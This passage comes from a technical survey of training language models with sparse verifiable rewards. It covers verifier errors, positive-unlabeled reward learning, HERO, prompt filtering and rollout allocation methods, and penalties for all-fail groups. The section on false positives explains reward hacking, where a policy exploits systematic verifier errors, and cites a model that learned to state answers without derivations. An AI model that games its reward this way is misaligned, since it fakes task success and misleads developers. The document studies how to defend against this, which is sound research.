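Balancing also changes what the classifier's score means. On a balanced set, a score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that the answer is correct. If only 1% of outputs are correct in use, multiplying those odds by 0.01/0.99 gives odds of one to eleven, or a probability of about 8%. A developer who reads the balanced score as a probability will accept many wrong answers.

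### Learning which problems are hard

Even a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can let a verifier take a shortcut. Suppose the solver succeeds in 95% of its attempts on half the problems and in 5% on the other half. Right and wrong answers are then equally common overall, but a verifier can still judge 95% of them correctly by identifying the hard problems, without using the solutions.

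A verifier that gives every rollout on a prompt the same score provides no training signal for GRPO, because every advantage is zero. It can still have high accuracy on a mixed test set.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, identified this shortcut while training a verifier on competition mathematics. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and used a program to compare the final answers with the reference answers. They dropped every problem whose solutions were all correct or all wrong, because such problems teach the verifier to lean toward accepting solutions to easy problems and rejecting solutions to hard ones. The verifier earned +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

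During training, the verifier's accuracy in judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. A run on the unfiltered data did worse, and the gap widened as training went on. This is direct evidence that the filter helps, but it comes from a single comparison, on the same test set that Shi and Jin used to choose their final checkpoint. On AIME 2025, which they kept for testing, the verifier reached about 96% accuracy with a majority vote over many verdicts.

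The filter only partly removes the shortcut. A problem with one correct solution out of 16 stays in the data, and a verifier that always answers "wrong" on that problem is right 15 times out of 16. Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for each problem would remove the shortcut, as would training on pairs of solutions to the same prompt. All three methods need at least one correct solution per problem, so the hardest problems drop out of the training set and the verifier has to generalise to them from easier ones.

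Shi and Jin tested this on a small scale. In a sample of 256 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, four problems had exactly one correct solution. Their procedure, which combines repeated verdicts with the number of solutions that agree on an answer, picked the correct solution for one of the four. They attribute the three misses to the underlying model's weakness at spatial reasoning, but four problems are too few to tell whether that is the cause or whether the procedure is generally weak when correct solutions are rare. However, a problem that is easier to solve is not always easier to check. The verifier erred on 17 of 64 solutions to a problem that the solver got right 67% of the time.

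### Correct answers that the checker rejects

The labels can also be wrong. Tao and colleagues collected 750 responses from three models to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify, and compared several checkers. A widely used rule-based checker recognised 10.1% of the correct answers. A more tolerant one recognised 68.4% and accepted no wrong answers, while a third recognised 38.6%, partly because it could not match a list with a set. Half of the problems either were chosen because checkers often fail on their answer formats or come from olympiads, so these figures overstate the failure rate on ordinary problems.

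False negatives make a task look harder than it is. If a checker recognises 10.1% of correct answers, a true pass rate of 10% appears as about 1%, and the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a rewarded success drops from 57% to about 8%. A reward model trained on these labels also learns to score correct answers in unusual formats as wrong.

Positive-unlabeled learning offers a way to fit a classifier when the successes are reliable and the remaining labels are not. It treats the remaining outputs as an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, derive the loss in a few steps. Let S be the known successes, F the failures, U the unlabelled outputs and η the share of successes in the mixture. With full labels the loss would be

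η · E_S[−log R] + (1 − η) · E_F[−log(1 − R)],

where E stands for the average over a set. The second term needs labelled failures, which are missing. But the mixture consists of successes and failures in the proportions η and 1 − η, so

(1 − η) · E_F[−log(1 − R)] = E_U[−log(1 − R)] − η · E_S[−log(1 − R)].

Substituting this gives a loss that uses only the known successes and the unlabelled outputs:

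η · E_S[−log R] + E_U[−log(1 − R)] − η · E_S[−log(1 − R)].

In words, the classifier pays for scoring unlabelled outputs highly, and then gets a refund for the successes that must be hidden among them. A large neural network can abuse the refund. If it memorises the known successes and pushes R towards 1 on them, the last term falls without limit. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, therefore use a version that puts a floor under the last two terms, since together they estimate a loss on failures and that cannot be negative:

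η · E_S[−log R] + max(−β, E_U[−log(1 − R)] − η · E_S[−log(1 − R)]),

with β a small allowance for noise in each batch.

The evidence comes from a simulated robot arm. For each of four tasks, Żołna and colleagues had 8,000 recorded episodes, about a quarter of them successful, and labelled only about one success in 16. They fitted a reward model, used it to score all the episodes, and trained a policy on the scored episodes. The positive-unlabeled loss raised the policy's average return from 173 to 214 on a sliding task and from 232 to 257 on a stacking task. Training with the true rewards gave 312 and 300, so the positive-unlabeled loss closed roughly a third of the gap between learned and true rewards.

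The loss has two weaknesses when a language model rarely succeeds. First, it corrects for mislabelled successes but not for class imbalance. At η = 0.01, the terms with the known successes have a weight of 1%, and the rest of the loss is almost the same as labelling every other output wrong. Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, well above the share of successful episodes, which gives the successes more weight but probably admits more false positives. Second, the derivation assumes that the known successes are typical of all successes. A checker that never accepts a list written as a set breaks this assumption, because the successes it misses all differ in the same way from those it finds.

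### False positives at low pass rates

A false positive rate that hardly matters on easy tasks can ruin the reward on hard ones. Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and f the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Among the outputs that earn a reward, the share that is correct is

t · p / (t · p + f · (1 − p)).

With t = 90% and f = 1%, 97% of rewards are true at a pass rate of 0.3, 48% at 0.01 and 8% at 0.001. False rewards outnumber true ones when the pass rate is below about f/t, which is 1.1% here. The other rows of the table apply the formula to error rates that Tao and colleagues measured.

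| Verifier | t | f | Correct share at p = 0.3 | at p = 0.01 | at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 90% | 1% | 97% | 48% | 8% |
| Strict rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% | 94% | 25% | 3% |
| Rule-based checker that fails on lists and sets | 38.6% | 1.6% | 91% | 20% | 2% |
| Generative verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 77% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% | 60% | 3% | 0.3% |
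| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% | 46% | 2% | 0.2% |

The five verifiers that Tao and colleagues measured had much better precision, between about 68% and 98%, because about half of the responses in the test were correct. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to how a verifier will do at a pass rate of 0.1%. The test is also too small to show that a verifier is accurate enough for that use. It contained roughly 360 wrong responses, so the tolerant checker, which accepted none of them, could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.8%. At that rate, over 90% of its rewards would be false when the pass rate is 0.1%.

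How much damage false rewards do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the verifier errs at random, accepting any wrong output with the same probability f. The average gradient of log π over failures is −p/(1 − p) · μ, where μ is the average over successes, so the expected gradient becomes

t · p · μ − f · p · μ = (t − f) · p · μ.

Random errors mainly add noise. They shrink the update slightly but don't change its direction. In the hypothetical example at p = 0.001, the policy needs about 14 times as many rollouts to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio, if the gradients of right and wrong outputs have about the same magnitude.

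The errors of a learned reward function are usually systematic. It may give high scores for a confident tone, a familiar layout or an unsupported claim that the answer has been checked, and the policy can learn to produce any of these. Suppose that 0.5% of rollouts contain a pattern that the reward function always wrongly scores as correct, while 0.1% of rollouts are correct. If the gradients have equal norms, the pattern contributes five times as much to the policy update as the correct answers do, and its share of rollouts initially grows at five times the relative rate. The policy may produce little except the pattern by the time correct answers become common enough to matter.

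This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task. Hard tasks favour it because policies solve them less often, while a trick that fools the verifier may be just as easy to find as on easy tasks. In the single-problem run, a recent example with a rule-based reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to state the answer without a derivation. The checker judged the answer correctly, but the reward did not distinguish reasoning from recall.

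Xu and Denil train a second classifier, D, to recognise situations in which the learned reward model is reliable. They use the annotated data as positive examples and treat the policy's own experience as an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. The policy receives the predicted reward where D exceeds 0.5 and zero elsewhere, which removes its incentive to seek situations where the reward model is unreliable. On tasks with few known successes, though, this method could also withhold reward from a correct solution that differs from the known ones.

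### Right answers from wrong programs

Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, treated rare success and ambiguous success as one problem. In their main application, a model turns a question about a table into a short program, and the reward is 1 if the program returns the right answer. One example asks which nation won the most silver medals. The answer is the USA, but the USA also won the most gold medals and is first in the ranking. Programs that look up either of those facts earn the same reward as the correct program, but they fail on tables where a different nation won the most silver medals.

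The first stage of the method searches for many different successful programs. Its objective gives equal weight to every success found so far, so it explores more widely than ordinary reinforcement learning, which tends to settle on successes that are already probable. The method stores these programs in a memory, and a second stage trains the policy on them.

The second part, Meta Reward Learning, learns to rank the successes. It multiplies the original 0/1 reward by a weighted sum of features of the program, such as its length and how many of its terms appear in the question:

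R_φ(a | x) = φᵀ f(a, x) · R(a | x),

where a is the program, f its features and φ their weights. Nobody labels programs as genuine or accidental. The method adjusts φ by how well the resulting policy does on other questions:

1. The policy's parameters θ take one gradient step towards a higher reward R_φ on the training questions, which gives new parameters θ′.
2. The method measures how often the policy with parameters θ′ succeeds on a validation set under the original 0/1 reward.
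3. Since θ′ depends on φ, the chain rule gives the gradient of that validation result with respect to φ, and φ takes a step along it.

A policy trained on accidental successes is expected to generalise badly, so weights that favour genuine programs should improve validation results.

Agarwal and colleagues used mazes to measure how much accidental success can hurt an agent's performance. The agent had to follow written directions to a goal, and the memory already contained a correct route for each training maze, so the agent did not have to find one by exploring. When trained only on the correct routes, it reached the goal in 92.6% of new mazes. When the researchers added routes that reached the goal without following the directions, success in new mazes fell to 69.8%, although accuracy on the training mazes stayed near 100%. Meta Reward Learning raised success in new mazes to 74.5%, recovering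 about a fifth of the loss.

The gains on real questions were small as well. On WikiTableQuestions, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 43.3% with the wider search and to 44.1% with the learned reward. On WikiSQL, it rose from 72.4% to 74.2% and then to 74.8%, so most of that improvement came from finding more successes through the wider search. The method can sort true successes from false ones, but it doesn't help with questions for which the model has never found a successful program. The extra reward is zero for every failed program, and the validation step uses only questions that already have a successful program in memory.

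### Combining a verifier with a reward model

A rule-based checker has few false positives but misses correct answers, and it gives every rollout in an all-fail group the same score. A reward model can rank those rollouts, but it accepts many wrong answers. Tao and colleagues combine the two in a method called HERO. For each prompt it first splits the rollouts by the checker's verdict. It then rescales the reward model's scores within each part, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Writing u for the rescaled score, the reward is

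−α + 2α · u for outputs that the checker rejects, and
1 − β + 2β · u for outputs that it accepts.

With α and β at 0.05, rejected outputs score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected output always scores below an accepted one, whatever score the reward model gives it. HERO also multiplies all the rewards on a prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores for that prompt vary more.

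Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems with easily verified answers, 2,000 with hard-to-verify answers, or 1,000 of each. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 48.2% on the easily verified tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-verify ones.

| Training problems | Test answers | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
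| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO came first in every row, and its averages were also the highest with a second model, OctoThinker-8B. Training with the checker alone on hard-to-verify problems left the model slightly worse on the easily verified tests than before, which is consistent with the checker rejecting many correct answers. HERO's lead over the better of the other two methods was smallest in that setting, at about two points, probably because a correct answer that the checker rejects still scores no more than α. A language model graded the hard-to-verify tests, and one of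 the two has only 250 questions, so differences of two or three points on those tests could be chance.

Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected outputs. When Tao and colleagues let the scores vary only among the rejected outputs, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily verified tasks and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the others. Increasing the reward model's size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters made little difference.

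In an all-fail group, however, the reward model alone determines which rollouts become more probable. The narrow band gives little protection if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because rewards spread over 0.1 then produce the same advantages as rewards spread over 1. The division also cancels the prompt weight. Tao and colleagues report that this weight adds 1.2 points on easily verified tests and 3.8 on hard ones, so either those gains are noise or their version of GRPO omits the division.

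The reward model's false positives did not prevent learning in these experiments, and even training on its scores alone improved the model by about seven points. But answers that are hard to verify can still be easy to find, and the model already solved nearly half of the test problems before training. At such pass rates, most answers the reward model accepts are correct, whereas on problems with a pass rate of 0.1%, nearly all of them would be wrong.

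## Choosing prompts and allocating samples

Developers can often get more signal from sparse rewards without changing the tasks or the rewards, by choosing which prompts the model attempts and how many rollouts to sample for each. Rollouts account for much of the compute used in training, and ordinary GRPO samples the same number for every prompt. The alternatives differ mainly in when they assess whether a prompt is worth sampling: before training, before each batch, after a full group of rollouts, or partway through a group.

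### Reward variance as a measure of usefulness

The variance of a 0/1 reward is p(1 − p), which is zero at pass rates of 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, explain why this matters for GRPO. The gradient of the pass rate is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average gradients of successes, g⁺, and failures, g⁻. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so the length of its update is about

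√(p(1 − p)) · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖,

and the first factor peaks at p = 0.5. At p = 0.05 it is 44% of its maximum, or 19% in the variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another argument for the same measure. When training penalises drift from the starting model, the distance between that model and the optimal policy depends mainly on the variance of the reward.

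Variance measures how strongly a prompt changes the model, which is not quite the same as how much the model improves. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rise in pass rate from one update as p(1 − p)², where p is the current pass rate. This estimate peaks at p = 1/3, so it favours somewhat harder prompts than variance does. Both measures fall to zero as p does, so both rank the hardest prompts near the bottom.

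### Filtering before training

The simplest filter samples each prompt a few times with the starting model and drops those that it always or never solves. These estimates of difficulty soon go out of date. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed prompts that were too easy or too hard from one of their training sets for calling external programs, but about 80% of the remaining prompts still gave no gradient during training. They therefore added a filter that updates during training and skips any prompt that the model solved in every rollout over the last one or two epochs (passes through the data).

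*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar practice for training a reasoning model. Its developers selected hard prompts by pass rate, then filtered them again with the current policy between major stages. Each time, they first sampled the model without extended reasoning, then with it, under a shorter length limit than in training. These passes removed the easiest prompts, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved. The report attributes most plateaus in training to prompts that were too easy or effectively impossible with the available rollouts, or to flaws in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than reasoning.

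Some developers use a different model to judge difficulty. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 123,000 problems. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model had failed all four attempts at each problem, which is only weak evidence that the problems are hard.

### Predicting pass rates during training

A sampler can also use earlier rollouts to predict pass rates before each batch. This is a form of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Self-Evolving Curriculum, a method from 2025, treats each category of problems as a machine and the average absolute advantage as its payout. With 0/1 rewards and GRPO's normalisation, that average is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so the method also favours pass rates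 near one half.

MoPPS keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's pass rate, draws a random value from each distribution and prioritizes prompts with intermediate values. The randomness gives prompts with few past rollouts a chance of being selected. DPS instead models how a prompt moves between unsolved and solved during training.

*LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that DPS kept returning to a small set of prompts, while MoPPS covered more of the data but selected more uninformative prompts early on. The paper's sampler divides each batch between prompts whose latest group was mixed and prompts that are new or whose latest group was uniform. It estimates the pass rate for the second kind from prompts with similar internal representations in the model. Choosing the second kind at random instead lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 39.2% to 37.5%.

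### Discarding uniform groups after sampling

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, popularized dynamic sampling. This method generates full groups for more prompts than the batch needs, discards groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. It needs no predictions, but it uses compute on groups that it then discards. If 26% of groups are mixed, filling a batch takes nearly four times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO.

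Liang and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math models, with groups of eight and the same training problems. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B rollouts | 7B accuracy | 7B rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0% | 573,000 | 45.2% | 369,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0% | 1,260,000 | 45.6% | 768,000 |
| MoPPS | 38.0% | 573,000 | 45.8% | 369,000 |
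| DPS | 38.2% | 573,000 | 45.8% | 369,000 |
| LEEPS | 39.2% | 573,000 | 47.5% | 369,000 |

Prediction matched dynamic sampling with less than half the rollouts. However, the differences between methods are small, and Liang and colleagues report the best score over a range of checkpoints, so gaps of a point or less may be due to chance.

Dynamic sampling does worse when methods are compared by how many rollouts they need to reach a given accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested a version that samples three times as many prompts as it needs, on four models with two group sizes each. In six of the eight settings, it needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO to reach the target accuracy, and in the other two it never reached the target. Cleaner batches improve each update, but in these runs the improvement was too small to make up for the discarded rollouts.

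The supply of useful prompts can also run out. In *Composition-RL* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base eventually solved about 75% of its 12,000 training prompts in every rollout, which left roughly 3,000 for dynamic sampling.

### Stopping partway through a group

Kim and colleagues' own method, Pilot-Commit, checks a prompt with a few rollouts before paying for the rest. In their runs with groups of 64, each step works as follows:

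1. The model writes 16 pilot rollouts for each of 384 prompts.
2. The method keeps prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%, and defers harder ones to a later epoch.
3. The model writes 48 more rollouts for each of 128 surviving prompts and trains on all 64.

One step of Pilot-Commit takes 12,288 rollouts, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for dynamic sampling. With groups of 64 or 128, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. With groups of 16, where the pilot uses half of each group, GRPO needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many.

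The pilot filter removes most hard prompts. It keeps a prompt only if at least two of 16 tries succeed, which happens only 19% of the time for a prompt with a 5% pass rate. Most of the savings therefore come from avoiding hard and solved prompts, and the method does little to find rare successes.

Pilot-Commit permanently removes prompts that the model solves in every pilot rollout. Kim and colleagues justify this with a GRPO run in which 81% of fully solved prompts were still fully solved one epoch later, and removal cut the rollouts per step by 23% with almost no change in accuracy. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the model no longer fully solving the prompt in 21% of 1,275 reviews, but concluded that developers should revisit solved prompts. Using about 2% of training prompts for such reviews raised their model's average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.3%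 to 64.1%. Some of the apparent forgetting in both studies must be due to chance, since a model with a steady 95% pass rate on a prompt fails at least once in eight tries about a third of the time.

*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) describes SARA, a method that checks each group after every round of rollouts. SARA keeps a group once it contains both a success and a failure, since further rollouts cannot change that. If the first n rollouts all fail, and every pass rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that a group of k will end up mixed is (k − n)/(k + 1). For a group of eight, this is 56% after three failures and 44% after four. With the paper's threshold of 45%, SARA stops sampling that prompt after four identical results and moves on to another.

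In small single-GPU experiments, SARA used 22% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% with SARA, 54.0% with dynamic sampling and 53.1% with DPS. DPS used less than a third of SARA's rollouts. Combining early stopping with prediction raised the average to 54.9% with about 40% more rollouts than DPS alone, so early stopping seems most useful as an addition to prediction. DPS beat uniform sampling by 6.6 points in these experiments but by only about one point in Liang and colleagues' tests, so the benefit of prompt selection varies greatly with the setup.

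### Dividing one budget among three prompts

Suppose a developer has 96 rollouts for three prompts with pass rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001. Li and colleagues show that a prompt with pass rate p needs an average of 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 rollouts to produce a mixed group, which is about 3, 20 and 1,000 for these prompts. The table shows how many rollouts each prompt gets under four ways of dividing the budget, and the chance that its group is mixed.

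| Division | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 | Expected mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 32 (over 99.9%) | 32 (81%) | 32 (3.2%) | 1.84 |
| Most mixed groups | 10 (99.8%) | 77 (98%) | 9 (0.9%) | 1.99 |
| Least gradient variance | 63 (over 99.9%) | 28 (76%) | 5 (0.5%) | 1.77 |
| Hardest prompt first | 8 (99.2%) | 8 (34%) | 80 (7.7%) | 1.41 |

The best division moves rollouts from the easiest and hardest prompts to the middle one. A uniform division would need 231 rollouts in total to give the middle prompt the same 98% chance of a success. Even with the best division, the prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 almost never produces a success, because 96 rollouts are too few.

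The third row follows VIP, the method in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). VIP predicts pass rates and divides the budget to minimise the total variance of the gradient estimates. For one common estimator, a prompt with n rollouts contributes a/(n − 1) to that total. If a is proportional to p(1 − p), the total is smallest when n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so the easiest of the three prompts gets the most rollouts. Compared with the uniform division, this makes the update less noisy but produces fewer mixed groups.

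In practice, allocators have to estimate the pass rates. Knapsack RL uses each prompt's success rate from the previous epoch as its estimate, p, and values each possible allocation by multiplying the chance of a mixed group by p(1 − p)². It gave some hard prompts as many as 93 rollouts without raising the total number of rollouts. On Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, this raised average benchmark scores by two to four points. Li and colleagues estimate that uniform allocation would need about twice the compute to achieve the same gain. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) also lets a prompt's share vary from one epoch to the next within a single overall budget.

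### Extra rollouts for unsolved prompts

*Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HORA, a method for finding successes on prompts that have not yet produced any. HORA samples every prompt eight times, then assigns the remaining rollouts one at a time to whichever prompt has the highest chance that the next one will bring its first success among the extra rollouts. After c successes in eight tries, it estimates the pass rate as (c + 1)/10, so a prompt with no successes can still receive more rollouts. The chance of bringing the first extra success falls with each further rollout on the same prompt. After eight failures, it is 0.1 for the first extra rollout, 0.024 for the eleventh and 0.006 for the thirty-first. Wang and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure gives the best allocation for their objective.

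For the three prompts above, the most likely pilot result is four successes on the first and none on the other two. HORA would then assign nine extra rollouts to the first prompt and 31 or 32 to each of the others, because eight failures are too few to tell a pass rate of 0.05 from one of 0.001. With 32 extra rollouts instead of the 24 from a uniform division, the middle prompt's chance of at least one success rises from 71% to 81%.

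In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, prompts with no success in eight tries made up 15% of the total and received 58% of the extra rollouts. On average, each of these prompts got 104 extra rollouts and ended with 3.6 correct answers. HORA's single-attempt accuracy was higher than GRPO's at 7 billion parameters and about the same at smaller sizes. The clearest gains were in pass@k at large k, which depends on the hardest problems. On AIME 2025, HORA raised the 7B model's pass@1024 from 66.7% to 73.3%. That is only two more problems out of 30, but pass@k at the largest k improved in 10 of the 12 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and benchmark.

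Wang and colleagues also tested other ways of allocating the same budget with Qwen2.5-3B. Pass@1024 on AIME 2025 was 70.0% with HORA, 63.3% with uniform allocation, 60.0% with VIP's rule and 56.7% when all the extra rollouts went to prompts with no success. These gaps also amount to only a few problems, but the order agrees with the three-prompt example. With an average of 16 rollouts per prompt instead of 32, HORA's advantage disappeared, because the first eight rollouts on each prompt left too few to reallocate.

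AERO, the method Zhang, Han and colleagues built around their Bayesian baseline, also gives extra rollouts to prompts whose rollouts all failed, two at a time until one succeeds. It cut training compute by about 48% with no loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction came from training on fewer rollouts, an average of 4.6 per prompt instead of 16.

### Whether to discard the hardest problems

Li and colleagues object that filters remove the problems a model could learn most from, since progress often comes from turning failures into successes. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found gains of up to 47% from training on the 10% of examples that the starting model failed most often, compared with 3% to 15% from easy ones. They attribute the gains to hard examples that kept producing both successes and failures. Their result supports keeping problems with low pass rates,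 but does not show that a model can learn from problems it never solves.

The case for discarding unreachable problems is that their rollouts could produce more successes on other problems. At a pass rate of 0.001, one expected success takes 1,000 rollouts, which would yield 50 expected successes at a pass rate of 0.05. Kim and colleagues' tests support a mild filter. Accuracy was highest when they skipped prompts with a pilot success rate below 12.5%, and slightly lower when they used no minimum or a minimum of 37.5%.

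Permanent removal is harder to defend, because many unsolved problems become solvable later. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO, the share of prompts with all-fail groups peaked at close to 95% in the first epoch and was about 20% after 600 steps. Some of the early failures may have been formatting errors, but a developer who removed every all-fail prompt at the start would have lost most of the training set. Zhu and Han also measured improvement on their unsolved problems during ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues' short continuations showed that labels change within a few steps, so one all-fail group is a poor reason to remove a problem permanently.

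These results favour setting hard problems aside and retrying them later, as Pilot-Commit and LEEPS do. But the results don't show how much the retries add, because both methods also change which other prompts the model trains on. A direct test would compare two runs with the same filter and rollout budget, one that retries the rejected problems and one that drops them permanently.

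## Drawing a signal from attempts that all failed

A developer who sets a hard problem aside has already spent compute on its failed rollouts, and several methods aim to turn those rollouts into a training signal. Some lower the probability of the failed outputs or train the policy to write more varied ones. Others add information missing from the reward, such as the goal a rollout did reach or a description of what went wrong.

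### Turning zero advantages negative

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes each group's advantages as if the group contained one more rollout with a perfect score. The policy doesn't generate this virtual rollout, and only its reward is used, to compute the group's mean and standard deviation. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, the rewards become eight zeros and a one, with a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.35 instead of zero. The method also changes the advantages in mixed groups. With one success among eight rollouts, the success's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.87, and each failure's falls from −0.38 to −0.53.

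The advantages in a group now add up to less than zero, which makes training less stable. To compensate, NGRPO clips updates more tightly for negative advantages (ε = 0.16) than for positive ones (ε = 0.24).

A shifted baseline is a simpler way to get this signal. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on a model that turns business problems into optimisation programs, tests a fixed baseline of 0.1, which replaces the group's mean when no rollout in the group succeeds.

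Nan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with NGRPO, GRPO, and DAPO, which discards all-fail groups. On AIME 2025, NGRPO's single-attempt accuracy was 10.9%, against 10.0% for both of the others. Its pass@256 was 60.0%, against 53.3% for the others, a difference of two problems out of 30. These small gains may not come from the all-fail groups, since NGRPO also changes the treatment of mixed groups and the clipping.

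### Where the removed probability goes

When a penalty makes one token less likely, other tokens must become more likely. A language model computes next-token probabilities from scores called logits. A gradient step of size η that penalises a token with probability π lowers that token's logit by η(1 − π) and raises every other token's logit by η times its own probability. Among the other tokens, those that were already most likely therefore get the largest increase.

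Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the model samples the third one in a rollout that fails. After a penalty with η = 1, a deliberately large step, the probabilities are 61%, 30%, 5% and 4%. Nearly all the removed probability goes to the most likely token, and the rarest token loses some even though it wasn't sampled. If the rarest token was the start of the correct solution, the penalty makes that solution less likely to be sampled. Penalising the most likely token instead would give 32%, 43%, 19% and 6%, which raises the rarest token's probability only slightly.

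Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, credit the analysis of this squeezing effect to Ren and Sutherland and test whether the effect steers a whole training run. They took outputs from the final model and checked whether the penalties alone would have made those outputs more likely at earlier points in training. In a run that used only penalties, the penalties consistently made those outputs more likely. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties opposed the updates from successful outputs and had no stable direction of their own. Wang and colleagues interpret this opposition as a way of sustaining exploration. An all-fail group contributes only penalties, but it shares a batch with groups that contain successes, so its effect could resemble either case.

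A uniform penalty also applies to everything the failures share, including grammar, formatting and correct early steps. Nan and colleagues observed a collapse with an earlier method that gives every wrong output an advantage of −1 and every correct one 0.1. The number of fully solved problems dropped sharply and wrong answers surged. They also cite experiments in which REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, came close to GRPO's performance when it either normalised advantages or dropped all-fail groups, but degraded severely when it did neither.

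The strength of the penalties matters in mixed groups too. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to diagnose faults in 5G networks and multiplied all negative advantages by a fixed weight. The final reward was 0.72 at full weight, 0.83 at a weight of 0.6, and 0.71 at zero, where the average output shrank to 16 tokens. An intermediate weight therefore worked best, at least when there was a success to compare the failures against.

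### Penalties that differ between failures

If uniform penalties do harm, a method could penalise some failures more than others. Feng and colleagues derive such a scheme, called LENS, by treating the policy as a classifier of correct answers. Suppose a problem has n correct outputs and an ideal policy divides its probability equally among them. Each then has probability D = 1/n, so the ratio z = π(y | x) / D can serve as an estimate of the probability that output y is correct. Fitting this classifier with the cross-entropy loss gives correct outputs a weight of 1, as in the ordinary policy gradient, and wrong outputs a weight of

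−z / (1 − z).

A wrong output with z = 0.5 gets −1, and one with z = 0.1 gets −0.11, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. In practice, D must also be estimated, because nobody knows how many correct outputs there are.

LENS then passes these values through GRPO's usual normalisation, which subtracts the group's mean. In an all-fail group, the more confident failures get negative advantages and the less confident ones get positive advantages. Training thus makes some wrong outputs more probable, in the hope that unusual attempts will lead to better ones. Feng and colleagues report higher pass@k than GRPO at every k they measured, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B on MATH, with most of the gain on the harder problems. LENS also reweights wrong answers in mixed groups, so part of the gain may come from those groups.

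NAPO, the method that Zhu and colleagues built on their study of newly solved problems, leaves mixed groups alone. In an all-fail group it works as follows:

1. For each token, it computes the exponential of the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is roughly the number of plausible continuations at that point.
2. It divides the average over the first 20% of the output by the average over the whole output. A ratio above 1 means that the model was most uncertain near the start.
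3. It rescales the ratios within the group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and uses the negative of the result as the advantage.

Four failures with ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9 would get advantages of 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −1. The argument for penalizing higher ratios more is that a token the model chose with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, so a penalty hardly changes its probability, while the same penalty can redirect the model to another approach where it was undecided.

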